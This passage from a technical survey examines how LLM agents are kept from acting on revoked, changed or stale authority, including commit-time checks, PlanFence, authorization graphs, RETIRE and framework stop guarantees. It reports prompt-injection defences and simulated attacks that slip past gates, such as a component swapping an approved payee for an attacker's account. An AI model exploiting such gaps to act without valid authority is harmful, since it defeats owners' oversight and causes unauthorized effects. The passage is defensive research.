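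A reservation's lifetime usually affects the window far more than differences between clocks do. Santos-Grueiro estimated that the clocks of two cloud servers in the same zone differed by less than a thousandth of a second. A shorter lifetime narrows the window, but more reservations expire before the agent can use them.

Some changes, such as a new customer message on the ticket, still stop an action after the approval service has issued a reservation, because they raise the ticket's version and the ticket system then refuses the reservation. But the approval service checks the completed dependencies and the eligible path only when it issues the reservation, so cancelling the agent's run afterwards doesn't affect the reservation. There is also little evidence on revocation during a reservation's lifetime, which Santos-Grueiro tested only in simulated time. In the trials with models, every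 revocation came before the approval service issued a reservation.

Revocation can take effect immediately if the resource checks current revocations just before acting. In the system described in *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), a verifier issues a single-use permit for an exact action, and the resource checks immediately before the effect whether anyone has revoked the grant behind it. If so, the resource refuses the permit, even if the verifier issued it before the revocation. Every resource therefore needs an up-to-date record of revocations. The researchers did not have to synchronize two real services in the prototype, because its resource receives the current state directly and applies its effects to a simulated world in memory.

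### What the proofs establish

Santos-Grueiro also wrote a mathematical model of commit-time authorization and proved its main properties in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In the model, other parties can revoke grants, raise version numbers, cancel runs or change anything else between the resource's steps.

The central theorem is that every effect in the resource's log had a complete and valid justification in the state that existed when it happened. If the policy also captures everything that real authority requires, then every effect was in fact authorized. Another theorem is that a reservation can be used only once, only for the exact action it names, and no more than τ + 2ε after it is issued.

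The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- Mediation is complete, so no write reaches the protected record without passing through the check.
- The check and the effect form a single step.
- The policy includes every fact on which authority depends.
- Clocks stay within the stated error.
- Issuers are honest and never reuse an identifier, nobody forges their signatures, and version numbers never return to an earlier value.

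Santos-Grueiro proved that several of these conditions are necessary by constructing counterexamples, which make up 20 of the 139 theorems in the project. If the resource acts on a selection made before a revocation, or if a write bypasses the check, an effect can occur without a valid justification. If the policy leaves out a relevant fact, the resource can apply a forbidden effect even if its check is atomic.

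The proofs are about the model, and nobody has proved that the Python programs behave like it. The two prototypes that use reservations also do not fully satisfy the assumption about issuers. In one, the premise refers to the ticket version that the agent saw instead of the version at which the manager gave approval. The two versions were the same in every test run, so this caused no errors there, but the strongest part of the theorem does not apply to that prototype. The model also leaves out crash recovery and policy changes. If the shop decides halfway through a job that discounts now need two managers' approval, the proofs don't cover the actions already under way.

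### Binding an action to the current policy

Santos-Grueiro also designed a system against prompt injection that has a mechanism for policy changes (*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, 2026). The design starts from the observation that an agent may need information from a source that should not control other parts of the action. For example, an agent repairing a program may take the name of the failing file from an error log, but the log should not determine which tool the agent uses or mark a change as approved.

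The gate first converts the agent's request into a standard form called an action manifest. It checks that each protected field, such as the tool or the recipient, comes from a source with authority over that field. Next it checks that a trusted validator has authorized the exact effect, which for a code change is the difference between the old and new files. It then checks that the agent has permission to make the call, including when the call is repeated or scheduled. If everything passes, the gate uses up that permission and receives an execution lease, which the tool needs in order to run.

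These checks rely on the manifest, which contains a digest of the action, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the action. The manifest also records on whose behalf the agent is acting, a snapshot of the trusted state, and the policy epoch, a version number for the policy. The gate rejects the action if somebody has edited it since validation, because the digest no longer matches, or if the permission comes from an earlier policy epoch.

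This would cover the shop's new discount rule if the rule is part of the policy. But an epoch can't distinguish changes that matter to an action from those that don't, so if one policy covers both discounts and refunds, a new refund rule would also invalidate a pending discount. Santos-Grueiro found the same problem in tests of commit-time authorization. In a test where unrelated facts had changed, gates using one counter for an entire service refused all nine harmless actions, while gates that checked only facts about the action itself allowed all nine. Both kinds refused every unauthorized action.

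An epoch check can also miss a withdrawn approval. If a manager cancels one approval and nobody advances the epoch, the manifest still matches unless the trusted snapshot records the cancellation. Commit-time authorization looks up the approval itself, so it doesn't depend on anyone advancing a counter for the whole policy.

Santos-Grueiro tested the manifest system in 400 episodes in which coding agents worked on software repositories. No unauthorized field, effect or call got past the gate, and the agents completed 231 of the tasks safely. Of the remaining 169 episodes, 73 ended because the software couldn't parse the model's output and 61 because the effect was never authorized. In the other 35, the agent's action was authorized but didn't solve the task. The study was about agents that read untrustworthy text, so it offers little direct evidence on instructions that change partway through.

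### Facts the check leaves out

All of these checks compare a stored description of what somebody authorized with the situation at the commit point, so how well they work depends on what the description includes. Shu (2026) tested this in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* by using a program to change the circumstances of 10,302 proposed actions after they were approved. The changes made 4,403 of the actions invalid. Checking only that the action was unchanged let through 60.5% of the invalid actions, and checking only that the authority behind the action was unchanged let through 39.0%. Checking both stopped all the invalid actions and accepted all 5,899 valid ones.

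A description can also include too much. An earlier version of Shu's check required the approval to have the same internal identifier at the commit point as before. The software sometimes regenerated an approval under a new identifier without changing what it permitted, and the check then refused valid actions. The revised check compares the approval's content, such as who may act, with what authority and under which policy.

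Shu then tried the revised check on 2,560 simulated attacks that Zheng and Yang had written for CONTINUITY. The check let through 25% of them, a reimplementation of CommitGuard let through 44.5%, and CONTINUITY let through none. Many of the attacks involve facts that Shu's check doesn't cover. In one kind, a component between the gate and the bank replaces the name of an approved payee with an attacker's account number, and the check has no record of which account belongs to the payee. Santos-Grueiro objects that the reimplementation of CommitGuard used a different policy and a different resource from the original.

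CONTINUITY's perfect score is less impressive because Zheng and Yang designed both the attacks and the defence. Santos-Grueiro ran their unmodified code on a separate set of cases. The code correctly refused a permit after the owner had revoked the grant behind it, but it also accepted a permit issued for version 7 of a ticket and applied the change to version 8.

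## The case for tracing which decisions rest on a changed instruction

Comparing version numbers works well when one program reads the order, makes the plan and submits the action. It can fail when one agent makes the plan and another carries it out. For example, a planning agent might read version 1 of the order and plan to dispatch the lamp. A shipping agent picks up that plan but reads the order after a cancellation has changed it to version 2. If the shipping agent's program submits the dispatch with version number 2, the gate compares 2 with 2 and finds no discrepancy.

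Here a gate could still look up the order's status and find it cancelled. But if the customer had switched from a white lamp to a black one, the order would still be active, and a gate that checked only its status would let the shipping agent send the white lamp. Catching that mistake requires a derivation record, which lists the exact versions the plan was based on.

### Why current information doesn't update the plan

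No program rewrites a stored plan when the order changes, so the shipping agent itself has to detect that the latest plan no longer matches the latest order.

Models that have a revised requirement sometimes act correctly even when the plan they are carrying out came from the original one. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, the September 2026 paper that introduced the PlanFence system, includes 30 workflows in which a requirement changed and no software checked the plans. In 28 of them, the plan came from the original requirement. In three of those 28, the agent carrying out the plan also had an outdated copy of the requirement, and it acted wrongly. In the other 25, the agent had the revised requirement, but it followed the old plan in 15 and acted correctly in 10. The researchers chose this way of counting after seeing the runs, so they used the result as motivation for a controlled test.

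A link from the plan to its source would not have been enough alone. The inherited memories in Nakayashiki's experiment had correct links to their sources, but the agents mostly didn't follow the one that mattered. PlanFence uses ordinary code to follow the links before every protected action, meaning every action that the application subjects to the check.

### Three versions to compare

For an action a and a record x that the action depends on, PlanFence compares three versions:

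- Fₐ(x) is the version the plan used.
- Cₐ(x) is the version the agent now holds.
- H(x) is the version the owner now has. The owner is the only party allowed to change the record, such as the shop's order service.

The paper's own example is a shipping plan that outlives a cancellation, just as in the lamp case. With the lamp order as x, the three versions can combine in several ways:

| Situation | Plan used | Agent holds | Owner has | What PlanFence does |
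|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order has not changed | 1 | 1 | 1 | Allows the dispatch |
| The customer has cancelled, and the shipping agent has not looked since | 1 | 1 | 2 | Fetches the order and requests a new plan |
| The shipping agent has read the cancellation but still has the old plan | 1 | 2 | 2 | Requests a new plan |
| The planner has made a new plan, but the shipping agent's copy of the order is old | 2 | 1 | 2 | Fetches the order and requests a new plan |

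Let D(a) be the set of records that the application has declared relevant to action a. The agent's information is current if Cₐ(x) = H(x) for every x in D(a). The plan is current if Fₐ(x) = H(x) for every x in D(a). A check that tests only the first condition allows the action in the third row of the table, and the cancelled lamp is shipped.

PlanFence requires all three versions to agree, so it requests a new plan if either the plan or the agent's copy is out of date. This is stricter than necessary in the last row, where the plan already accounts for the cancellation. The paper describes this rule as deliberately conservative.

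### From the plan back to the instruction

PlanFence reads the first of the three versions from the plan itself. When the planning agent stores a plan, the application attaches the identifiers of the records it put in the model's context, so the model doesn't have to report what it relied on. Each identifier is a digest of the record's content and its own links, so nobody can change a record without changing its identifier. If the shipping agent later downloads version 2 of the order, the plan still links to version 1, so refreshing the agent's information can't make an old plan look new.

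Before a protected action, the software goes through these steps:

1. It notes which version of each declared record the agent holds.
2. It follows the links back from the plan until it reaches a declared record on each branch. If the plan came from a stock review and the review came from the order, it passes through the review and stops at the order.
3. It blocks the action if a link leads nowhere, or if two branches lead to different versions of the same record. That could happen if a plan combined a packing list made from version 1 with an address label made from version 2.
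4. It asks each owner for the current version, and blocks the action if an owner fails to reply.
5. It downloads any record for which the agent's copy is out of date.
6. If all three versions agree, it allows the action. Otherwise it asks the agent for a new plan and records the versions behind that one.
7. It repeats the check on the new plan. If anything has changed again, it blocks the action.

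The software needs to stop at the first declared record because version 2 of the order may link to version 1 as its predecessor. If it kept going, it would trace every plan back to version 1 and block every dispatch.

Allowing only one new plan keeps the agent from replanning forever, but a record that changes often can stop the work. In a small live test, the owner changed the requirement again while the model was writing its replacement plan, and PlanFence blocked all nine attempts. The check also isn't atomic. In a test with continuing updates, one of the 252 actions that PlanFence allowed had an input that changed about nine milliseconds after the owner's reply reached the agent.

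### Optimistic concurrency control

Databases have used the same basic method for decades. When programs share a database, one may change a record that another has read and still relies on. The usual remedy in the 1970s was to lock records, which made other programs wait. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, pointed out that most of this waiting is unnecessary if two programs seldom need the same record at the same time. They proposed letting programs run without locks and checking for conflicts at the end.

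In their method, a transaction (a set of reads and changes that belong together) has three phases. In the read phase it reads whatever it needs and makes its changes on private copies, while the system keeps a list of everything it has read, called the read set. In the validation phase, the system compares this list with the records that other transactions have changed in the meantime. If Rⱼ is the read set of transaction j and Wᵢ is the set of records that transaction i changed, the simplest version of the test requires

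Wᵢ ∩ Rⱼ = ∅

for every transaction i that finished writing after j began. If the sets overlap, the system discards the private copies and starts transaction j again. If they don't, the write phase makes the copies public.

An agent's plan corresponds to the private copies in Kung and Robinson's system, the dispatch to the write phase, and the derivation record to the read set. The two methods also handle missing evidence the same way. Kung and Robinson's system keeps only a limited number of old write sets, and validation fails if one it needs is gone.

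Kung and Robinson put validation and writing into one step that no other transaction can interrupt, which closes the gap that PlanFence leaves open. If a transaction keeps failing, their system runs it once more while blocking all others, so it is sure to finish. This would work badly for an agent, because the customer could not cancel the lamp while the model was making a new plan to ship it.

A database transaction has one read set, which the system can discard when the transaction ends. But a plan may wait for a day and then go to an agent that did not help make it, so PlanFence stores the list with the plan.

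*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) had already applied the database method to agents that share documents. The S-Bus server logs every document an agent fetches, and rejects the agent's contribution if another document it fetched has since changed. Khan tested this with four agents that each designed one part of a data pipeline and had to keep it consistent with the other three. The check reduced the number of contributions that relied on an outdated version of another part from 590 of 639 to none of 638. The agents all worked at once on closely connected parts, so conflicts were far more common than they would be in most jobs.

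### Plans that pass from one agent to another

The S-Bus log works well when the agent that acts is the one that did the reading. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* compared this case with one in which a second agent acts on the first agent's plan, using 30 recorded model decisions and an unchanged S-Bus validator. When one agent planned and acted in the same session, S-Bus detected a changed requirement in all 30 trials. When a second agent inherited the plan and read the revised requirement, S-Bus detected none of the 30 conflicts, because its log for that agent contained only the new version. The researchers then gave S-Bus the versions the first agent had used to make the plan, and it detected all 30.

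The comparison logic was already adequate and lacked only the list of versions. PlanFence recovered that list from the plan's links and detected the conflict in 29 of 30 trials. The remaining trial timed out during system startup.

An up-to-date plan can still be wrong. In 30 further trials the requirement never changed, and every configuration correctly classified the plans as up to date. Two of the actions were still wrong, because the model had made a mistake with the requirement.

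The researchers also ran live workflows in which five agents, all using the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, handled reservations, orders or software deployments. In each of 30 runs, the requirement changed after the planning agent had finished. PlanFence detected the change every time, obtained one new plan and completed the task. An agent that only refreshed its information acted on the stale plan in all 30 runs.

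That contrast makes the alternative look worse than it is. The freshness-only agent refreshed its information after writing its action, so the revision could not have influenced that action. In a later set of runs, the agent refreshed first and took the correct action in 28 of 30. It still completed none of the tasks, because the agent auditing the result had the old requirement and issued a mistaken correction. PlanFence avoided this by passing the checked requirement to the auditor.

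Better delivery of updates to every agent might therefore have closed much of the gap. The trials without any check are better evidence for tracing, since agents in those trials had the revised requirement and still followed the old plan more than half the time. Another system in the live test kept its derivation records in one shared store and also completed all 30 tasks. PlanFence's advantages over that system are shorter delays, less network traffic, and letting each owner keep its own records.

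### When only part of an instruction changes

PlanFence requests a new plan whenever a declared record changes. A model may be able to write another plan in a second or two, but permissions are harder to replace because a person has to give them again. Suppose a user approves flights for two passengers, A and B, and then moves B's trip to Saturday. An agent that discards every approval has to ask again about A, whose trip hasn't changed, while one that keeps every approval may book B on a flight the user has never seen.

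Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, published in September, describe a way to withdraw only the affected permissions. Their software keeps a graph of everything a task's permissions depend on. The graph contains three types of node:

- Authority nodes record what the user has permitted, such as a travel date or a maximum price.
- Evidence nodes record facts from a trusted source, such as the airline's current fare.
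- Derived nodes record what follows from the others, such as the amount the user will pay.

An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a value and a version number, and a derived node also lists the versions of its parents, the nodes it came from. The software also records whether each derived node's value is current (available) and whether the user has permitted that value (authorized). A price, for example, can be current without being authorized.

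Six operations can change the graph:

| Operation | Effect on the graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Records an instruction or limit from the user | B's fare may cost up to $100 |
| Revise | Replaces part of an existing permission | B will travel on Saturday |
| Revoke | Withdraws a permission | The user no longer wants a ticket for B |
| Observe | Records a fact from a trusted source | The airline quotes $80 |
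| Confirm | Records approval of a displayed action and its consequences | The user accepts a cancellation fee |
| Group | Records which details several actions share | A and B take the same flight but have their own seats |

Only a verified source can trigger Observe, and only an authenticated reply from the user can trigger the other five. The model can propose a booking but can't add a permission for it.

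For each derived node v, the developer chooses one of three rules for deciding whether the user's permission extends to it. Every quantity in the rules is either 0 or 1:

- Inherit: auth(v) = avail(v) × the product of auth(u) over the permission-bearing parents u
- Bounded: auth(v) = avail(v) × b(v) × the product of auth(u) over the permission-bearing parents u
- Confirm: auth(v) = avail(v) × q(v)

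The Inherit rule is for values that add no new consequence, so permission for the parents is enough. Bounded also requires a stated limit to hold, and b(v) is 1 when it does. Confirm requires the user to have approved this particular version of the value, and q(v) is 1 when they have. For example, a user who spends a nonrefundable $500 travel certificate on a $348 fare loses the remaining $152. Permission to pay with the certificate doesn't cover that loss, so under Confirm the software has to disclose it and get separate approval.

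### An $80 fare that rises to $120

Suppose the user sets a $100 limit for B's ticket and the airline quotes $80. The payment is a derived node with the Bounded rule, and its parents are the quote and the limit. Then the quote rises to $120.

| Moment | Quote | Limit for B | Payment node | Available | Authorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The airline quotes a fare | $80 | $100 | $80 | Yes | Yes |
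| The fare rises | $120 | $100 | $80, from the old quote | No | No |
| The software recalculates the payment | $120 | $100 | $120 | Yes | No |
| The user raises B's limit | $120 | $120 | $120 | Yes | Yes |

When the fare rises, the quote gets a higher version number that no longer matches the one listed in the payment node, so the software marks the payment unavailable. Recalculating updates the payment, but it still isn't permitted. The software shows the user the booking, the new fare and the $20 by which it exceeds the limit, and asks whether to raise the limit for B. The user can raise the limit and confirm the booking in a single reply.

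Passenger A's booking stays valid throughout because none of its nodes depends on B's quote or B's limit. If Δ is the set of nodes that an operation changes directly, the software updates only

I = Δ ∪ {every node that depends on a node in Δ, directly or through others}

and leaves the rest of the graph untouched. A change to a detail that A and B share, such as the flight in a Group operation, would affect both bookings.

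The rule also affects what happens if the fare drops back to $80 before the user replies. Under Bounded, the payment is authorized again as soon as the software recalculates it, since $80 is within the limit. Under Confirm, an earlier approval of the same $80 would remain invalid, because the user gave it for an older version.

### Asking only for what is missing

The software checks every state-changing action the agent proposes against the graph. It blocks any action that breaks a business rule, such as an airline's ban on cancelling a certain type of ticket, even if the user approves it. If the action breaks no rule but lacks a fact or a permission, the software starts what the paper calls minimal repair. If nothing is missing, the action can go ahead. Just before sending it, the software confirms that every node it relied on still has the same version number and uses up the permission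 so the agent can't repeat the action.

Minimal repair leaves out requests that another answer would make unnecessary. Let M be the set of missing items. The software requests

F = {m in M : no other item in M leads to m through Inherit rules alone}

Suppose a booking lacks a source value, two values derived from it under the Inherit rule, and an unrelated approval. The software requests the source value and the approval, then derives the other two values itself. If one of those two used the Confirm rule instead, the software would request it too, because supplying its source doesn't approve it.

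Wang and colleagues prove that F is the smallest set of requests that covers everything missing at that moment. They don't claim that it leads to the shortest conversation. For example, the source value may turn out to be a fare above the limit, and the software then has to ask the user another question.

### Results on airline and retail tasks

The researchers tested the system on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a second model plays the customer. Three models each attempted the 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks once. Two reviewers, both GPT-5.6-Sol, judged whether each change to the database complied with company policy and had adequate permission. A person settled their disagreements.

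| Tasks and model | Tasks with an unsafe write, unguarded | With the graph | Tasks completed safely, unguarded | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8 | 0 | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5.6-Terra | 18 | 4 | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| Airline, Gemini-3.6-Flash | 23 | 2 | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Retail, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 1 | 86.8% | 85.1% |
| Retail, GPT-5.6-Terra | 15 | 1 | 59.6% | 69.3% |
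| Retail, Gemini-3.6-Flash | 8 | 0 | 78.1% | 82.5% |

With the graph, the number of tasks with an unsafe write fell from 75 to 8 over all 492 runs. Three other guards, which check tool calls against rules or permissions, left between 41 and 45. Safe completion rose in five of the six settings, so the drop didn't come from refusing everything. In one airline task, a customer wanted a $396 cabin upgrade and then a flight change that brought a $510 refund. The unguarded agent ended the conversation without making either change. With the graph, the agent made both, and the customer approved each one separately.

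These figures only partly concern changed instructions, because the tasks come from a general customer-service benchmark. In another recorded case, a customer asked to cancel an economy ticket that didn't qualify for cancellation and said an earlier representative had approved it. The unguarded agent misjudged the 24-hour refund window and cancelled the ticket, while the guarded agent declined. This success came from checking the rules, and any gate that applied the airline's policy correctly would have achieved it.

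The ablations, in which the researchers removed parts of the system and repeated the airline tasks, help to separate the contributions. Adding up the three models gives these totals:

| Version of the system | Tasks with an unsafe write, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| No guard | 49 |
| Checks each action, with no structured repair and no memory between actions | 19 |
| Checks and repairs, but forgets permissions between actions | 14 |
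| Full system | 6 |
| Full system, but any change cancels all permissions | 21 |
| Full system, but it requests every missing item | 16 |
| Both of these changes | 18 |
| Full system without separate approval of consequences | 18 |
| Full system with individual permissions in place of groups | 18 |

Checking each action accounts for most of the improvement, from 49 unsafe tasks to 19. Keeping the graph between actions, which lets the software trace a change, is associated with the later drop from 14 to 6.

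The lower half of the table is hard to interpret. A system that cancels all permissions after any change should be more cautious than the full system, yet it had 21 unsafe tasks and did worse than the version that forgets permissions after every action. Extra questions may have made the conversations confusing, but each task was attempted only once, so some of these differences could easily be chance. The full system allowed no unsafe actions on ClosureBench, a controlled test that the researchers built around changing permissions, which is more direct evidence that the mechanism works as designed.

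### Dependencies that nobody recorded

Both systems can trace a change only along existing links. PlanFence compares only the records that the application has declared. If the shipping plan also relied on an undeclared note that the customer would be away until Friday, the customer could change that date without triggering a new plan.

In the Authorization Closure Graph, developers list the dependencies of every tool by hand. For cancelling a retail order, these include who owns the order, whether it is still pending, how the customer paid and where the refund will go. If cancelling also voided a discount on another order and the developers forgot to include it, the graph would show the cancellation as fully authorized even though the customer had never seen that they would lose the discount. Wang and colleagues list correct specifications among the conditions their system depends on.

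PlanFence starts from a plan and works back to its sources. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a withdrawn record and works forward to everything that came from it. Suppose a support agent concludes from a faulty lookup that an order qualifies for a refund, and a customer profile repeats that conclusion. When the conclusion is withdrawn, MemTX also takes the profile out of use until the software can rebuild it. If the agent has already paid the refund, MemTX flags the payment for attention, which a check made only before new actions would not do. But MemTX has the same limit as PlanFence, because the paper states that it never repairs a derivation that nobody wrote down.

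Software could try to find the links by itself. The simplest way is to log what an agent reads, as S-Bus does. In Khan's main test, though, only 26.1% of the agents' references to shared documents were to documents they had fetched in that same step. The rest came from earlier in the conversation. Keeping the log for the whole session captures many more of these, but it can't show which documents influenced the result. Khan also had agents list the documents they had used at each step, and between 32% and 49% of the entries were wrong, depending on whether a model or a person checked them.

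Adding a document to the log that the agent didn't use is the safer mistake, because at worst it leads to an unnecessary new plan or a block. Updating the log without redoing the work is more dangerous. Khan tried a version of S-Bus that detected a reference to an old document and fetched the latest copy, but left the agent's text unchanged. The log was then up to date, so the contribution passed the check, and the results were as corrupted as with no check.

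Another option is to have a model work out the links. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (Retinraj, 2026) tested this on 120 artificial workflows in purchasing, scheduling and resource allocation, each with about 15 connected decisions. A model listed the facts behind every decision, and after each of four changes the software had it redo only the decisions that the links pointed to. Of the two models tested, one found 94.9% of the links and the other 82.4%. After the changes, the entire plan was correct 87.6% of the time with the first model and 73.3% with the second. With a complete set of links, the figures were 98% and 100%.

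When Retinraj deleted about 30% of the links in a subset of 30 workflows, neither model produced a fully correct plan, partly because one wrong decision made the whole plan count as wrong.

Many of the missing links involved options the agent had not needed at first. An agent that finds supplier A suitable may never look at suppliers B and C, so its record mentions only A. If A later becomes unsuitable, the software can detect that the decision has to change but lacks the facts to choose a replacement. Retinraj then gave the models a directory of all the available records, without their contents, before they listed the links. With the directory, one model's plans for 60 new workflows were correct every time, and the other's 84.8% of the time.

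*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful way to infer links. Suppose a user is free on Friday afternoon and the agent plans a meeting for three o'clock. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon but doesn't mention the meeting. The paper's system, StateGraph, picks out pairs of statements that might be connected and has a model judge whether the second would still hold if the first were false. If only the free afternoon supports the meeting, StateGraph sends the plan back for revision. Older truth maintenance systems, which Doyle introduced in 1979, also withdrew conclusions that had lost their support, but somebody had to supply the links.

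In 50 cases that the researchers wrote themselves, StateGraph was better than a reimplementation of an earlier system at finding the consequences of a change, especially those three or more steps away.

Asking what would still hold is meant to separate dependence from similarity. *PACMI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns that a hotel is sold out on 10 January. The software marks the agent's earlier memory of the hotel as superseded and follows the links to whatever depended on it. A similarly worded memory that didn't depend on it stays active, whereas a search for similar text might have removed that memory too.

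Inference from text also misses whatever the text leaves out. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a system that checks a draft answer for outdated premises. The paper notes that an open-ended recommendation often depends on unstated facts about the user, and that these are often the facts that have changed.

For a short plan, it may be better to skip the tracing and start again. When Retinraj's models recalculated every decision from the current facts, their plans were correct 99.4% and 100% of the time, at only slightly higher cost than when they used links they had found themselves. Starting again is much less attractive when a job has taken hours. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that agents record the inputs to each piece of work, so that after a change they can redo only the pieces whose inputs have changed. The paper presents this as a direction for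 research and leaves open when an old result is safe to reuse, because a fresh run might gather different inputs and reason differently.

An application can avoid most of these gaps by declaring every record it puts in the model's context. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* describes this as safe as long as the plan carries the exact version of each record. The agent will then sometimes replan after a change to a record that hadn't affected the plan. The list will also omit any instruction that reached the agent by a route the application didn't log, such as a remark in another agent's message.

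## The case for cutting off work that belongs to an old instruction

Cutting off old work requires much less than tracing, which needs a record of what each plan was based on. Suppose staff halt the shop's agent at 10:06 and restart it at 10:07 with new instructions. If every request carries a label for the run that produced it, software can refuse everything from the earlier run without working out which requests concerned the lamp. This also stops work based on an instruction that nobody logged, such as a remark in another agent's message. But a person or a program has to declare the old run over, and all of that run's requests have to pass through the software that refuses them.

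### What keeps running after a cancellation

Cancelling a request changes what a program does next, but it doesn't recall work the program has already handed over.

An agent's program usually sends its context to a model server, which returns the reply a few tokens at a time. Finished tokens wait in a queue until the program collects them. If the program cancels the request, the server plans no further steps for it, but the queued tokens still arrive, and any calculation already sent to the graphics processor continues to its next stopping point. *Serving a Revisable World*, which NVIDIA researchers published in October 2026, measured both effects in vLLM. Across 18 ordinary cancellations, programs received a total of 170 tokens from obsolete requests. Even a few such tokens could matter if they complete a request to dispatch a parcel. In another test, a replacement request waited 3.2 seconds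 for the old one to reach a stopping point.

Tools are harder to stop because many programs can only send a running tool a request to stop, and the tool has to check for it. Khan tested this in *Stop Means Stop* (2026) on Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. A task that regularly reported its progress received the cancellation and did not carry out its action. An otherwise identical task that sent no progress reports completed the action after the calling program had received the cancellation.

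Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, found a similar fault in Crewroom, a harness (the program around a model that runs the agent loop) that Joshi built. In three trials of Crewroom's one-shot mode, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. Each time, Crewroom immediately recorded the result as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its side effect. Crewroom also reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, although that command ran to completion too. When the harness's engine crashed, however, the command stopped in all three runs.

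The false report can cause further damage. A model that reads "aborted before completion" may reasonably issue the command again, and the shop would then ship two lamps.

### Replacing one version with the next

The NVIDIA researchers call their system of version numbers RETIRE. The agent's program groups model requests into what the paper calls scopes. Each scope has one current version, and every request, calculation and piece of output carries the version number it started under. The server compares that number with the current one when output enters the queue, and again when the receiving program collects it. The second comparison catches tokens that became obsolete in the queue.

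In the paper's example, a coding agent is changing an API, the set of commands that a program offers to other programs. Partway through, the user asks it to keep the API and change only the code behind it. The reply in progress is now useless, but the model has also read much of the project's code, which the new plan needs too. As a model reads, the server stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text twice. RETIRE discards the old output and keeps the useful part of the cache, in five stages:

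1. **Advance.** The server raises the scope's version number from e to e + 1 and from then on rejects any output labelled e.
2. **Fence.** It starts no more calculations for version e and halts the current ones at the next safe point. Each worker confirms that it will write nothing more to the cache.
3. **Align.** It finds the longest opening passage that the old and new contexts share, and checks that the cached results for that passage are complete and came from the same model and settings.
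4. **Resume.** Version e + 1 starts from those results and processes only the remaining text.
5. **Reclaim.** The server frees the old version's other memory once nothing is using it. The new version doesn't wait for this.

The researchers summarise the order as "revoke first, preserve second". If the new version started reading the cache while an old calculation could still write to it, that calculation could corrupt the new reply without publishing anything itself. Such damage is easy to miss. When the researchers blanked the inherited cache's contents but left its labels and size unchanged, the model's output changed in all three trials. Restoring the contents brought back the correct output.

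The stages also affect how long a user waits for the new reply. With an ordinary cancellation and a fresh start, the wait is roughly

T(abort) = T(tail) + T(full)

where T(tail) is the time the old work takes to reach a stopping point and T(full) is the time needed to process the whole new context. With RETIRE it is

T(versioned) = T(safe) + T(align) + T(suffix)

which is the time to reach a nearer safe point, check the shared passage and process the rest. The researchers measured the two savings separately and together, using a context of 8,192 tokens that was 90% unchanged:

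| Method | Median time to first output | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cancellation and fresh start | 1,127 ms | – |
| Faster halt only | 1,068 ms | 5.6% |
| Reused cache only | 1,011 ms | 10.3% |
| Both | 951 ms | 17.1% |

The 17.1% depends on comparing RETIRE with a slower system that started from nothing, but vLLM can already reuse cached text that is still in memory. RETIRE was 1% to 2% slower than vLLM's own method when all of that text was still in memory. It was faster when other requests had pushed the old text out, because it had reserved the part that the new version needed.

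The case for the version check itself is stronger. With the check, no obsolete tokens reached the receiving program. The researchers also replayed the timing of real interruptions from the busiest two minutes in a month of recorded coding-agent sessions, when 24 revisions arrived in three bursts. With ordinary cancellation, the server delivered about 40,000 obsolete tokens, and only 3 of the 9 final versions produced any output. With RETIRE, it delivered no obsolete tokens, and all 9 made progress. The replay used artificial text and an unusually busy period, so the difference would usually be smaller.

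RETIRE controls only the model server, and the paper leaves actions in outside services to the agent's program. If the model finished writing the dispatch request at 10:03 and the program sent it to the warehouse, raising the version number at 10:06 does not cancel the request. The program also has to tell the server that the work is obsolete and choose the scope. If the lamp order and another customer's refund are in the same scope, replacing that scope because of the lamp order also interrupts the refund.

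### What an operator expects from a stop

Outside the model server, operators rely on the controls in agent frameworks, the toolkits with which developers build agents. Khan defines four guarantees that these controls appear to offer:

| Control | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | No action that needs approval takes effect before the decision | The discounted lamp stays in the warehouse while the manager decides |
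| Reject | A rejected action never takes effect | The manager refuses the discount, and the lamp never ships at that price |
| Resume | Each action takes effect at most once | The agent continues after a pause and doesn't ship a second lamp |
| Cancel or time out | Once the caller has seen the stop, the run has no further effects | Staff see "cancelled" at 10:06, and nothing ships at 10:10 |

Vendors don't formally promise any of this. Khan infers it from documentation, practical guides and the names of the controls. Khan describes the failures as a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves open whether each one is a bug.

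Khan judges the guarantees at the commit point, so a cancelled tool can keep calculating without breaking the fourth guarantee, as long as it changes nothing outside. The guarantees also hold however long the pause lasts, so a manager can take a minute or an hour to decide.

Khan tested six widely used frameworks, and none met all the guarantees. Crewroom wasn't one of the six, but it had commands that finished after a reported stop, which would break the fourth guarantee.

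Joshi adds that once the harness accepts a stop, it should start no new tool or model request, withdraw every open approval question, and stop any helper agents. If a question stayed open, a manager might click "Allow" at 10:08 and start a step that staff had halted at 10:06. The harness should also tell the model only what is true. If it reports a withdrawn question as a refusal, the model may conclude that the manager rejected the discount, when nobody had made a decision.

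To test this, Joshi replaces the model with a script so the stop can arrive at a chosen moment: before a request goes out, halfway through a reply, during a tool call, while an approval question is open, or while the harness waits to retry. The test repeats the cases most prone to timing errors thirty times. It orders events by sequence number because, by clock time, a request sent in the same millisecond as the stop can look as if it came afterward.

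Crewroom passed its tests for new work, open questions and helper agents. It failed the requirement to give the model accurate information because it had wrongly reported commands as aborted. One stop test also failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi never found the cause. The passes are weaker evidence than the failures because Joshi both built and assessed the harness.

### A gate that remembers cancelled runs

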